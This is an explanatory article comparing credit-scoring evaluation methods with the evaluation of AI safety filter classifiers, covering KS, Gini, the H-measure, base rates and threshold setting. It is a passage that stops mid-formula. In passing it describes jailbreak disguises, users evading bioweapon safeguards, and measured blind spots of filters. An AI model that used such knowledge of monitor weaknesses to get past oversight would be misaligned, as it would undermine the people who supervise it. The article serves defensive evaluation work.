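# Credit Scorecard Methods Applied to AI Safety Filters: Which Carry Over and Which Mislead

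## What do a credit scorecard and an AI safety filter have in common?

Credit scoring ranks people by how likely they are to default, which means failing to repay what they borrowed. A bank does this with a scorecard, a model that gives each loan applicant or customer a number, and it lends to applicants whose number falls on the right side of a cut-off. Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now use a similar tool called a safety filter, a classifier that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, and blocks those above a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists such classifiers among the safeguards on the company's generally released Claude models.

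A bank and an AI developer both reduce a case that nobody has time to investigate to a single score, then act on it. Banks have spent decades working out how to test such scores, how to notice when they become less accurate, and when to rebuild the model behind them. Whether these methods work on a safety filter depends largely on two facts about its traffic: harmful requests are very rare, and some of the people who send them are trying to get past the filter.

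### How a bank builds a scorecard

To build a scorecard for new loans (an application scorecard), a bank collects the details of past applicants as they stood on the day of the application, and looks up how each loan turned out. It also has to decide what counts as a bad outcome. Default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, though each bank's modelling team sets its own definition (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). The period over which the bank watches for a bad outcome is called the outcome window.

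*Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text dated March 2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's credit card manual for examiners, gives a similar definition for low-risk borrowers, with 90 days of delinquency as one mark of a bad account. It gives the usual minimum sample as 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The bank has to estimate how the rejected applicants would have repaid, because nobody knows.

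Next the bank divides each characteristic, such as income or length of employment, into a few bins. In *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, Szepannek (2020) describes an automatic first pass that an analyst then checks and changes, variable by variable. Szepannek notes that many people consider this the most important part of the work. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) lists the usual constraints: every bin should hold at least 5% of the cases and some of each outcome, and risk should move in one direction from bin to bin. No regulator requires these constraints, but they make the model more stable and easier to explain.

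Each bin then gets a weight of evidence (WoE), which compares its share of all good cases with its share of all bad ones:

$$\mathrm{WoE}_j = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of all good cases that fall in bin } j}{\text{share of all bad cases that fall in bin } j}\right)$$

Szepannek works through a well-known German data set of 1,000 loans and builds the model on 707 of them, 494 good and 213 bad. Loans running for at least 8 but under 16 months account for 194 of the good cases and 59 of the bad, or 39.3% and 27.7%. Their weight of evidence is therefore ln(0.393/0.277), about 0.35. Loans of 44 months or longer account for 26 good cases and 29 bad, and come out at −0.95. (Szepannek's software flips the sign; the formula above follows du Pisanie and colleagues.)

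A logistic regression then estimates how much each characteristic should count once the others are in the model:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b_0 + b_1\,\mathrm{WoE}_1 + \dots + b_k\,\mathrm{WoE}_k$$

Here the odds are the expected number of good cases for each bad one. The bank rescales the result so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds, then rounds it. In Szepannek's example, a score of 600 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, or a 5% chance of default. Every 50 points doubles the odds, so 650 corresponds to 38 to 1, or 2.6%. A loan term of 8 to 16 months adds 18 points, and a term of 44 months or more subtracts 48. The score is the sum of the points for all the characteristics, so a clerk could calculate it by hand.

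The cut-off turns the score into a decision. On the 293 loans that Szepannek held back for testing, accepting everyone with 492 points or more lets in 148 applicants, of whom 11 defaulted (7.4%). Lowering the cut-off to 448 lets in 185, of whom 22 defaulted (11.9%). Defaulters make up 30% of this data set, and Szepannek warns that this share may not be typical of real scorecard work, but in any data set a lower cut-off brings in more customers and makes the average customer riskier. Some banks also set a band of scores around the cut-off and send applicants within it to a human reviewer.

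After launching a scorecard, a bank has to wait to find out whether its predictions are accurate. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next 12 months. If the scorecard is accurate, about five of them will default, but the bank can't count the defaults until the 12 months are over. Meanwhile, it can check whether today's applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build the model. FDIC examiners also look at whether delinquency rises steadily as scores get worse, and expect management to act when it no longer does.

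### How a safety filter works

A safety filter is usually a language model smaller than the one it protects. In the standard design, as described in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the filter checks a prompt, and optionally the response, against a list of hazards and returns a verdict. Current models of this type have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They commonly screen each prompt before the main model receives it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) attributes this arrangement to the volume of traffic, which is too large for staff to review by hand.

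A safety filter can score the request, the answer, or both. A filter that scores only the request can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but a request can hide its purpose. A filter that scores only the answer misses answers that replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's current design, which scores the answer together with the request that led to it.

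Unlike a bank, which has to wait to see whether a borrower repays, the developer of a safety filter can get labeled examples immediately by requesting prompts that are harmful or harmless. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained filters on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all of them, following a written constitution that sets out permitted and restricted content. The researchers then disguised the prompts with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates (wordings meant to get a request past a model's safeguards).

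This method's weakness is that the harmless half may be too easy to classify. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), many synthetic data sets contain too few harmless prompts that use the same words as harmful ones. An example is a toxicologist's question about treating nerve agent poisoning. A filter trained on few such prompts relies on keywords and blocks the toxicologist's question.

Besides blocking an exchange that gets a high score, a developer can also let it through and log it, route it to a different model, or escalate it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review accounts and conversations that the company's automated systems flag as possibly violent. The staff look at the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on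 for a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal.

### Recall, false positive rate, precision and base rate

People easily confuse four quantities used to judge a filter. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad, which means defaulters in lending and harmful exchanges in a filter's traffic. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked exchanges that are harmful.

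Recall looks only at harmful exchanges and the false positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither moves when harm becomes rarer. Precision does, and Bayes' formula gives the relation:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful (both figures are assumed for illustration). Then 10,000 exchanges are harmful and 99,990,000 are harmless. If the filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it blocks 9,000 harmful exchanges and 99,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 9,000 divided by 108,990, or 8.3%, so roughly eleven of every twelve blocked exchanges are harmless.

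With the same recall and false positive rate, a model applied to a loan portfolio where 5% of borrowers default would have a precision of 97.9%. Its precision is higher only because bad cases are 500 times more common. OpenAI makes the same point about its detection systems in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It compares them to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

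### How common are the bad cases?

Defaults in retail lending are common enough to count. Du Pisanie and colleagues call default probabilities between 1% and 10% commonplace, depending on the product. This is a statisticians' description of typical model outputs, and a particular lender's actual default rate may differ. But a bank with 100,000 customers in that range can expect between 1,000 and 10,000 defaults to learn from.

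No published figure for AI services directly measures how common harmful requests are. The closest come from an October 2025 document in which OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A person in distress is also not necessarily making a harmful request, so the figures are mainly useful for showing the order of magnitude. A category of serious concern can easily account for only one message in several thousand.

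Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest version of Anthropic's filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, while an earlier version had refused 0.38%. Neither number is a base rate, because a flag rate includes harmless exchanges flagged by accident and leaves out harmful ones that the filter missed. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% reflects a change of filter and doesn't show whether users became better behaved. The newer figure does mean that the filter caught at most 5 harmful exchanges in every 10,000.

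Between May 2025 and April 2026, a misapplied internal setting left around 133 million exchanges by contractors unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later used one of its models to check them for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming (paid or in-house attempts to get past a safeguard in order to measure and repair it). Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. There was about one unexplained flag for every two million exchanges, though this ratio is rough because a transcript can hold several exchanges. Contractors doing assigned work also don't represent the public well, so the rate among customers could be much higher.

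Enforcement counts are easier to find but harder to use. Anthropic (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned. It does not compare these counts with a total number of accounts or exchanges, and some bans may have nothing to do with harmful requests, since the grounds include breaking the company's rules on supported regions. A newer count shows that Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, from January to June 2026. Most of those (12,614) came from matching uploads against known images, and only 2,018 came from a classifier.

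None of these documents gives the share of all exchanges that are harmful, and no developer seems to have published it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume in their cost calculations that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. At the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000, harmful exchanges are 100 to 1,000 times rarer than defaults in an ordinary loan portfolio.

### Where the two settings differ

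| | Credit scorecard | AI safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the label, and when | The borrower, by paying or not paying, typically over the next 12 months | A person or a model applying a written policy, often before launch |
| How common bad cases are | Often 1% to 10% | No overall figure; 0.01% in the imaginary service |
| Whether people adapt | Change comes mostly from the economy, demographics and new markets | Some users deliberately disguise what they want |
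| What each error costs | A lost loan against lost revenue | Possible harm to third parties against a refused legitimate user |
| How fast the model is replaced | When validation shows that it has eroded | About a year between two published Anthropic versions |

The difference in labels probably causes the most trouble. A lender has to wait for its label, but the label records whether the borrower made the payments, which doesn't depend on the bank's opinion. A filter's label is available quickly but records someone's judgement. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Labelling requests may be easier than grading responses, but it still requires judgement. A developer also seldom learns what a user did with an answer, so later events rarely correct a bad label.

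People have reason to adapt to both scorecards and filters, but filters face more deliberate evasion. Credit applicants want to look creditworthy, and banks run separate scores to detect fraud. But the FDIC attributes scorecards' loss of predictive power to economic change, demographic shifts and entry into new markets, none of which is an attempt to defeat the model. Filter developers describe something more like a contest. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports for CNN on five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their research to evade Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards.

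The bank's biggest advantage is that it can weigh the revenue from approving more people against the losses they bring, because both are sums of money. A filter developer has to weigh wasting a chemistry student's afternoon against, at the extreme, helping someone with a weapon, and those harms have no common unit.

A bank whose scorecard is performing worse can simply move the cut-off and put off a rebuild until the decline looks lasting. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025 and a redesigned system in January 2026, after its testers had found two classes of attack on the old one. A bank with a 12-month outcome window would barely have finished evaluating the first model by then.

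### The scorecard tools

The FDIC chapter covers all of the tools below. Szepannek names the Gini coefficient and the KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) statistic as the two most popular measures of a scorecard's performance.

- The **KS statistic** is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad cases.
- The **Gini coefficient** measures ranking quality, and equals twice the area under the ROC curve (which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold) minus one.
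- **Cut-off setting** is the choice of the score at which the decision changes from accept to reject, or from pass to block.
- **Reject inference** is a family of methods that estimate how rejected loan applicants would have repaid.
- The **population stability index** (PSI) is a number that compares the binned distribution of scores now with the distribution at development.
- **Champion-challenger testing** means running a new model on a random share of cases beside the model in use.
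- **Model governance** is the set of rules on who documents, approves, independently checks and periodically reviews a model.

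## What do KS and Gini reveal when harmful requests are rare?

The KS statistic and the Gini coefficient measure how well a score separates bad cases from good ones. Banks like them because each summarizes a whole scorecard in one number. A developer can calculate both for a safety filter, and a low value is a warning that the scores are close to useless. A high value is much less informative, because a filter on a busy service must block only a tiny share of harmless exchanges, and both statistics depend mostly on thresholds that would block far more of them.

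### How the two statistics work

Suppose that a filter gives higher scores to exchanges that look more harmful, and blocks everything above a threshold $t$. Raising the threshold lowers both the recall and the false positive rate. KS is the widest gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_t\,\bigl[\text{recall}(t) - \text{false positive rate}(t)\bigr]$$

KS is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of harmful and harmless exchanges. It is also the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that score above any one threshold, because each share is one minus a cumulative distribution. KS is 0 if the two groups have the same score distribution, and 1 if some threshold separates them completely. Smirnov proposed it in 1939 as a test of whether two samples come from the same population. Lee (1997), of the credit bureau Equifax, observes in *Comments On Validation Methods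 For Two Group Classification Models* that the credit industry adopted the test value as a measure of performance more or less by convention.

Gini is based on the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the average recall when every false positive rate from 0 to 100% counts equally:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}\;d(\text{false positive rate}), \qquad \mathrm{Gini} = 2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1$$

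The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0.

KS is calculated at a single threshold and Gini across all of them, so they can disagree. Lee simulated a case in which one group's scores fall inside the range of the other's. KS was 14.72 out of 100, while a measure similar to Gini was zero because the score was useless for ranking. Lee considers such cases very rare and says the usual measures work well most of the time.

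KS and Gini use only recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the base rate, so making harm a thousand times rarer changes neither. This helps a bank compare portfolios with different default rates, but for a filter it hides the main difficulty, which is that harmful requests are rare.

### A filter that wins on both statistics and catches less

In this hypothetical example, two filters are compared on a service that handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Both filters give harmless exchanges scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful exchanges are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 under Filter A, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 under Filter B.

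| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gini | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Recall at the KS threshold | 93% | 88% |
| False positive rate at the KS threshold | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Precision at the KS threshold | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.05% | 39% | 64% |
| Precision at a false positive rate of 0.05% | 7% | 11% |
| Harmful exchanges missed at a false positive rate of 0.05% | about 6,100 | about 3,600 |

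Either KS would be very good for a credit scorecard. But at the threshold where Filter A reaches its KS, it blocks about 9,300 harmful exchanges and 6.7 million harmless ones, or one in 15 of all harmless exchanges. In a loan portfolio with 5% defaulters, the same error rates would still give a KS of 0.87, but precision would be 42%.

A false positive rate of 0.05% is more realistic, since the newest filter from Cunningham and colleagues flagged that share of production traffic. At that rate, each filter blocks about 50,000 harmless exchanges, but Filter B catches roughly 2,500 more harmful ones than Filter A, even though Filter A has the higher KS and Gini.

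This happens because the two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of 2.3%. Filter A has higher recall above that rate, which covers almost 98% of the horizontal axis, but any usable threshold lies below it, where Filter B has higher recall. Because AUC averages recall evenly across the axis, false positive rates below 0.05% can contribute at most 0.0005 to AUC and 0.001 to Gini. A filter's recall in that range could rise from 0 to 100%, and its AUC, rounded to two decimals, might not change.

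KS goes wrong in a slightly different way. It subtracts the false positive rate from recall, so a percentage point of each counts equally. In the imaginary service, a point of recall is 100 harmful exchanges and a point of false positives is 999,900 harmless ones. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) point out in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* that if there are 1,000 legitimate card payments for every fraudulent one, KS treats a missed fraud as 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm.

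By the same reasoning, KS gives a missed harmful exchange 9,999 times the weight of a wrongly blocked one. Somebody worried about bioweapons might well accept that weight, or a higher one, but it depends on how rare harmful exchanges are. If they became ten times rarer, the weight would rise about tenfold, although no single exchange had become more dangerous.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that crossing curves are likely in practice, because developers usually improve a model in small steps and so compare models that perform similarly. Hand cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues compared several classifiers on ten data sets. Only one of the data sets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

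The same reversal occurs among real filters. *PromptShield* (2025) compares detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI model will read. Among the older detectors, PromptGuard had the highest AUC, at 0.874. That corresponds to a Gini of about 0.75, which would look respectable in a scorecard validation report. Yet InjecGuard caught more attacks at low false positive rates, though still only 20.4% of them at a false positive rate of 1%.

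### Hand's critique of Gini in lending

Gini can mislead a bank too. Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, imagines applicants of whom 10% are bad. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0.5 for good applicants and −0.5 for bad ones. The bank accepts everyone who scores above 0. Among the accepted applicants, 4.7% are bad and the Gini is 0.32.

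Hand then changes only the bad applicants' scores, to a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. More of them now pass the threshold, and the bad rate among accepted applicants rises to 5.3%. Yet Gini almost doubles, to 0.63, because the accepted bad applicants now cluster just above the threshold while the good ones spread far above it. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but that doesn't help the bank, which has already lent to both.

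In a second version, Hand also raises the share of bad applicants to 21.1% and moves the threshold so that the bank still accepts 65% of applicants. The bad rate among accepted applicants rises to 12.3%, and Gini is 0.64.

Hand's diagnosis is that Gini and KS use information that has no bearing on the decision. If a bank treats everyone above the threshold alike, it makes no difference how far above it they score. What counts is how many people end up on the wrong side. So Hand proposes two measures that use only counts. Where one of the actions is rejection, the measure is simply the bad rate among accepted applicants. Where the bank eventually learns the outcome on both sides of the threshold, it is a weighted count of mistakes:

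$$M_2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{bad cases treated as good} + \frac{1-P(t)}{P(t)} \times \text{good cases treated as bad}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of customers and $P(t)$ is the estimated probability that a customer exactly at the threshold is good. The fraction in front of the second count is the relative cost the bank has implicitly accepted by setting the threshold there.

Error counts are enough to choose between the two imaginary filters. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, both block the same number of harmless exchanges, but Filter B misses about 2,500 fewer harmful ones, so it is better however serious the developer considers a miss. Hand's bad rate among accepted applicants also applies to filters, as the number of harmful exchanges among every million that pass, which is 61 for Filter A and 36 for Filter B. A bank learns its bad rate by waiting for repayments, but a developer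 can only estimate the rate for a filter.

### The H-measure and its critics

The count-based measures need a threshold, or at least a cost for each type of error, and a developer may know neither when choosing between filters. Gini avoids this by averaging over thresholds. Hand showed in 2009 that this amounts to averaging over possible costs, with weights that depend on the scores of the model being tested, so two models get different weights. He compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

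The H-measure, which Hand proposed instead, uses the same weights for every model. Let $c$ be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless exchange and $1-c$ the cost of missing a harmful one, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. For each value of $c$, the calculation takes the threshold with the smallest loss:

$$L(c) = \min_t\,\bigl[\,c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{false positive rate}(t) + (1-c)\,\pi\,\bigl(1-\text{recall}(t)\bigr)\bigr]$$

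It then averages $L(c)$ over a fixed distribution of costs and compares the result with the average for a useless filter. An H of 0.4 means the filter removes 40% of the loss that a useless one would cause.

The result now depends on the distribution chosen for the costs. Hand's original default treated the two errors symmetrically. Researchers with very unbalanced data, including one whose bad class was only 0.032% of the data, found that unsuitable. So in 2012 Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default, a Beta distribution with parameters $1+\pi$ and $2-\pi$, which peaks at the single cost used in KS.

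With this default, the H-measure is about 0.11 for Filter A and 0.43 for Filter B, so it correctly ranks Filter B higher, though partly by accident. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the distribution peaks at the KS cost but slopes away so gently that the peak hardly matters. Half its weight falls on cases where a missed harmful exchange is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful block, and only 2% on cases where it is over 100 times as bad. That might suit a filter against mild insults, but a developer worried about weapons would have to replace the default. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend choosing one's own distribution whenever possible.

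Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, dispute Hand's argument that the AUC is incoherent. Hand's derivation assumes that users always pick the best threshold for their costs, which they call overly optimistic because the best threshold on a validation set may not be the best one on new data. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and all costs are equally likely, the AUC measures expected loss with the same weights for every model, so Hand's objection no longer applies.

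They also show that the H-measure is a small variation on an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its original cost distribution was as arbitrary as a uniform one. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's assumptions arbitrary too. A more practical complaint is that the usual calculation has to smooth out any dents in the ROC curve first, which, as *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) points out, makes the classifier look better than it is.

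Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept Flach and colleagues' mathematics as correct but dispute the assumption behind it. They give the example of a disease that affects about one person in 2 million. Nobody screening for it would want to flag 90% of the population, yet the AUC gives that possibility as much weight as flagging a sensible proportion.

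This reply seems decisive for safety filters. If a developer set the threshold at the score of a random exchange, there would be a 50% chance of blocking more than half of all traffic. The AUC may well be coherent, but it assumes a way of choosing thresholds that no developer would use. The objections to the H-measure's default costs also stand, and a developer who can specify the costs has little need of a default.

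### What KS and Gini are still good for

KS and Gini can still be useful early in development, when a team may not have chosen a threshold. Hand explicitly declines to say that they are never appropriate, and the criticism applies when an action depends only on whether a score is above or below a threshold. A team choosing between twenty rough versions of a filter can use the AUC to discard those that rank requests badly. Calculating the AUC requires no cost estimate, and another team with the same data will get the same number. Hand lists this objectivity among the AUC's merits.

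KS and Gini also depend only on the order of the scores. Lee notes that rescaling the scores leaves KS unchanged. Gini also stays unchanged as long as the order does. A team can therefore use either metric to compare a model that outputs probabilities with one that outputs arbitrary points.

KS and Gini can also be estimated from a fairly small test set. With 5,000 harmless exchanges and 500 harmful ones, Filter A's KS of 0.87 would have a margin of error of only about 0.02. Both statistics work well as a first check, and a sudden fall in either is worth investigating. They become misleading when a developer uses them to choose between two good filters.

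### Measures for the thresholds that a filter can use

The simplest replacement is recall at a fixed low false positive rate. The developer decides what fraction of harmless users it is willing to refuse, sets each filter's threshold to produce that rate, and compares how many harmful requests the filters catch. In the example, one filter catches 39% and the other 64%. The rate has to be low enough, because at 1% the same filters catch 75% and 80%, which makes the choice between them look much less important than it is.

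Partial AUC averages recall over a range of low false positive rates rather than measuring it at one rate. Hand's 2009 paper mentions versions by McClish (1989) and by Dodd and Pepe (2003). For false positive rates between 0 and 0.1%, Filter A's average recall is about 36% and Filter B's is about 62%. Partial AUC is useful when a developer knows the threshold will be strict but hasn't settled on a value. The developer still has to choose an upper limit for the false positive rate, and the result depends on that choice.

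A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and average precision is the area under it. Precision depends on the base rate of harmful requests in the test set. At 1 in 10,000, Filter A's average precision is about 15% and Filter B's about 53%. If half of the test set is harmful, the figures become 98% and 97%, and Filter A again scores higher. So a developer who tests on a balanced benchmark has to recalculate precision for the expected base rate before drawing the curve. This takes one line of arithmetic with Bayes' formula.

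Of the three, recall at a fixed false positive rate is probably the best default, since it doesn't depend on the base rate and is easy to understand. Precision at the real base rate is a good addition, because reviewers can use it to estimate how many of the flagged users are innocent.

### How much data the far tail needs

All three measures depend on the few harmless exchanges with the highest scores, and a test set may contain hardly any of these. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a test set with 5,000 harmless exchanges should produce two or three false positives.

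If the developer sets Filter A's threshold at the third-highest of those 5,000 scores, there is a 95% probability that the true false positive rate lies between 0.012% and 0.14%. Across that range, Filter A's true recall rises from 25% to 51%, and its precision in the imaginary service falls from 17% to 3%. Partial AUC is only slightly more stable. Up to a false positive rate of 0.1%, it averages over five harmless scores, and one odd exchange among them can shift the result.

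With 200,000 harmless exchanges and the threshold at the hundredth-highest score, the range for recall narrows to 36% to 41%. Harmless exchanges are easy to collect because nearly all real traffic is harmless. At the assumed base rate, though, a random sample of 200,000 exchanges would contain about 20 harmful ones, so someone should read the flagged exchanges before counting them as false positives.

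The sample of harmful examples also adds sampling error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates the variance of one classifier's error rate with the standard formula $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the error rate measured on $n$ examples. For a recall of 39% on 500 harmful examples, this gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. The formula assumes that the examples are independent, and 500 rewordings of the same ten attacks carry much less information than 500 different attacks.

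Published figures can rest on small counts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. If these behave like independent events, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.59 points. The sample was large enough to show that the filter did not refuse people constantly, but too small to distinguish a filter that adds 0.3 points from one that adds 0.5.

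A larger sample doesn't help if it doesn't resemble production traffic. For several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each filter's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production, two of these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic. A false positive rate set on test data therefore may not hold in production, where two filters with the same test rate can differ by about a factor of two.

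Kramár and colleagues found far larger differences between types of harmless prompt. Their probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Google's Gemini model, wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. A single false positive rate for the probe would be hard to interpret without knowing the mix of prompts used to measure it.

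They also tried a metric with hard cut-offs for the false positive rate, but dropped it as too confusing because the results jumped. Such jumps are to be expected when a handful of examples determines whether a filter is within the limit. Adding harmless data or reporting recall at several false positive rates makes the jumps smaller.

### What filter evaluations report

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use a mix of these measures. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, may be the most common headline measure in research papers. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 gains of 1 to 2 points over an earlier filter, averaged over three tasks. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for filters that check a model's reasoning as well as its answers, adds the false positive rate and the share of unsafe content that a filter misses.

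F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it depends on the test set's base rate in the same way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists a precision of 95.2%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 87 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter. Assuming half of the test prompts were harmful, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 4%. In the imaginary service, a filter with those error rates would have a precision of 0.2%, and its F1 would fall from 87 to below 1.

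Some evaluations do report precision-recall curves. *GuardNet* (2025) describes them as particularly informative when one class is much rarer than the other, and gives average precisions of 99.7% and 100% for its own filter. With such imbalance, the curves are informative only if the test set is as imbalanced as the traffic or the results are corrected to match it.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for local linguistic contexts, reports the false positive rate alongside the area under the precision-recall curve. It includes the false positive rate because false positives in the field annoyed users and made the filter more expensive to maintain. It also notes that many filters that are language models answer only "safe" or "unsafe", without a score to which a threshold could be applied. The evaluator has to recover a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first word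 of its verdict.

Several sources report recall at a fixed false positive rate, but the rate varies widely. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports it alongside the AUC and allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. Against prompt injection, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.803 and caught about half of the attacks at that limit. At a 10% false positive rate, the imaginary service would refuse 10 million harmless exchanges, so even this modest recall is impractical.

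*ExpGuard* (2026) reports the share of harmful finance, medical and legal prompts that a filter catches when its false positive rate is limited to 1% or 5%. At the 1% limit, Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the harmful prompts overall and only 21.4% of the medical ones. *ExpGuard* cannot report this share for prompts from HarmBench, a popular benchmark, because they are all harmful and measuring a false positive rate requires harmless prompts.

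*PromptShield* reports 94.8% recall at a 1% false positive rate for its best detector. A smaller version beats all the older detectors only at false positive rates above 0.1%, so the ranking can change again at lower rates.

The developers of large services come closest to reporting the rates that matter. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds at a 0.1% refusal rate and then measured how many known jailbreaks got through, which amounts to measuring recall at a fixed refusal rate. Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for each type of prompt and combine them into a score that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They warn that most of the settings they compared have overlapping confidence intervals, so the apparent ranking of the methods may not be reliable. Partial AUC seems to be little used in published filter evaluations, perhaps because readers can't convert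 it directly into numbers of refused users and missed attacks.

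## Where should the blocking threshold be set, and can the score be read as a probability?

A developer who compares filters at a fixed false positive rate still has to choose that rate. A bank can calculate its cut-off because its scores correspond to known odds and it can estimate what each kind of mistake costs. The same calculation would work for a safety filter given the same inputs, but a filter's score usually isn't the probability it looks like, and people disagree about how bad a missed harm is.

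### How lenders scale scores and set the cut-off

As in Szepannek's example, a bank scales its scores so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{offset} + \text{factor} \times \ln(\text{odds}), \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{\text{points to double the odds}}{\ln 2}$$

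An example in DZone's *credit scoring analytics and scorecard development* sets 600 points at odds of 50 to 1 and doubles the odds every 20 points, which gives a factor of 28.9 and an offset of 487.1. A bank can put several scorecards on one scale, so that 600 points represent the same risk on each.

The scale holds only if the log-odds rise linearly with the model's output, which isn't guaranteed for machine-learning models. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) fits a cubic curve instead. On one proprietary data set, this kept the number of points needed to double the odds closer to its intended value.

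Once scores correspond to odds, the bank sets the cut-off where the expected profit from an applicant equals the expected loss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) discusses a German loan data set that assigns a profit of 1 if a customer repays and a loss of 5 if the customer defaults. With these values, the bank breaks even at five good customers for each bad one, which is a default probability of one in six, or about 534 points on the scale above.

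Elkan objects to how the data set presents these costs. Its table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good applicant and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. This mistake doesn't change the cut-off, which depends only on the difference in cost between accepting and refusing each type of applicant, but any total calculated from the table would be wrong.

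### The general rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a wrong refusal and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed harm. Letting the exchange through costs $p\,c_{FN}$ on average, and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. The developer should block when passing is the more expensive choice:

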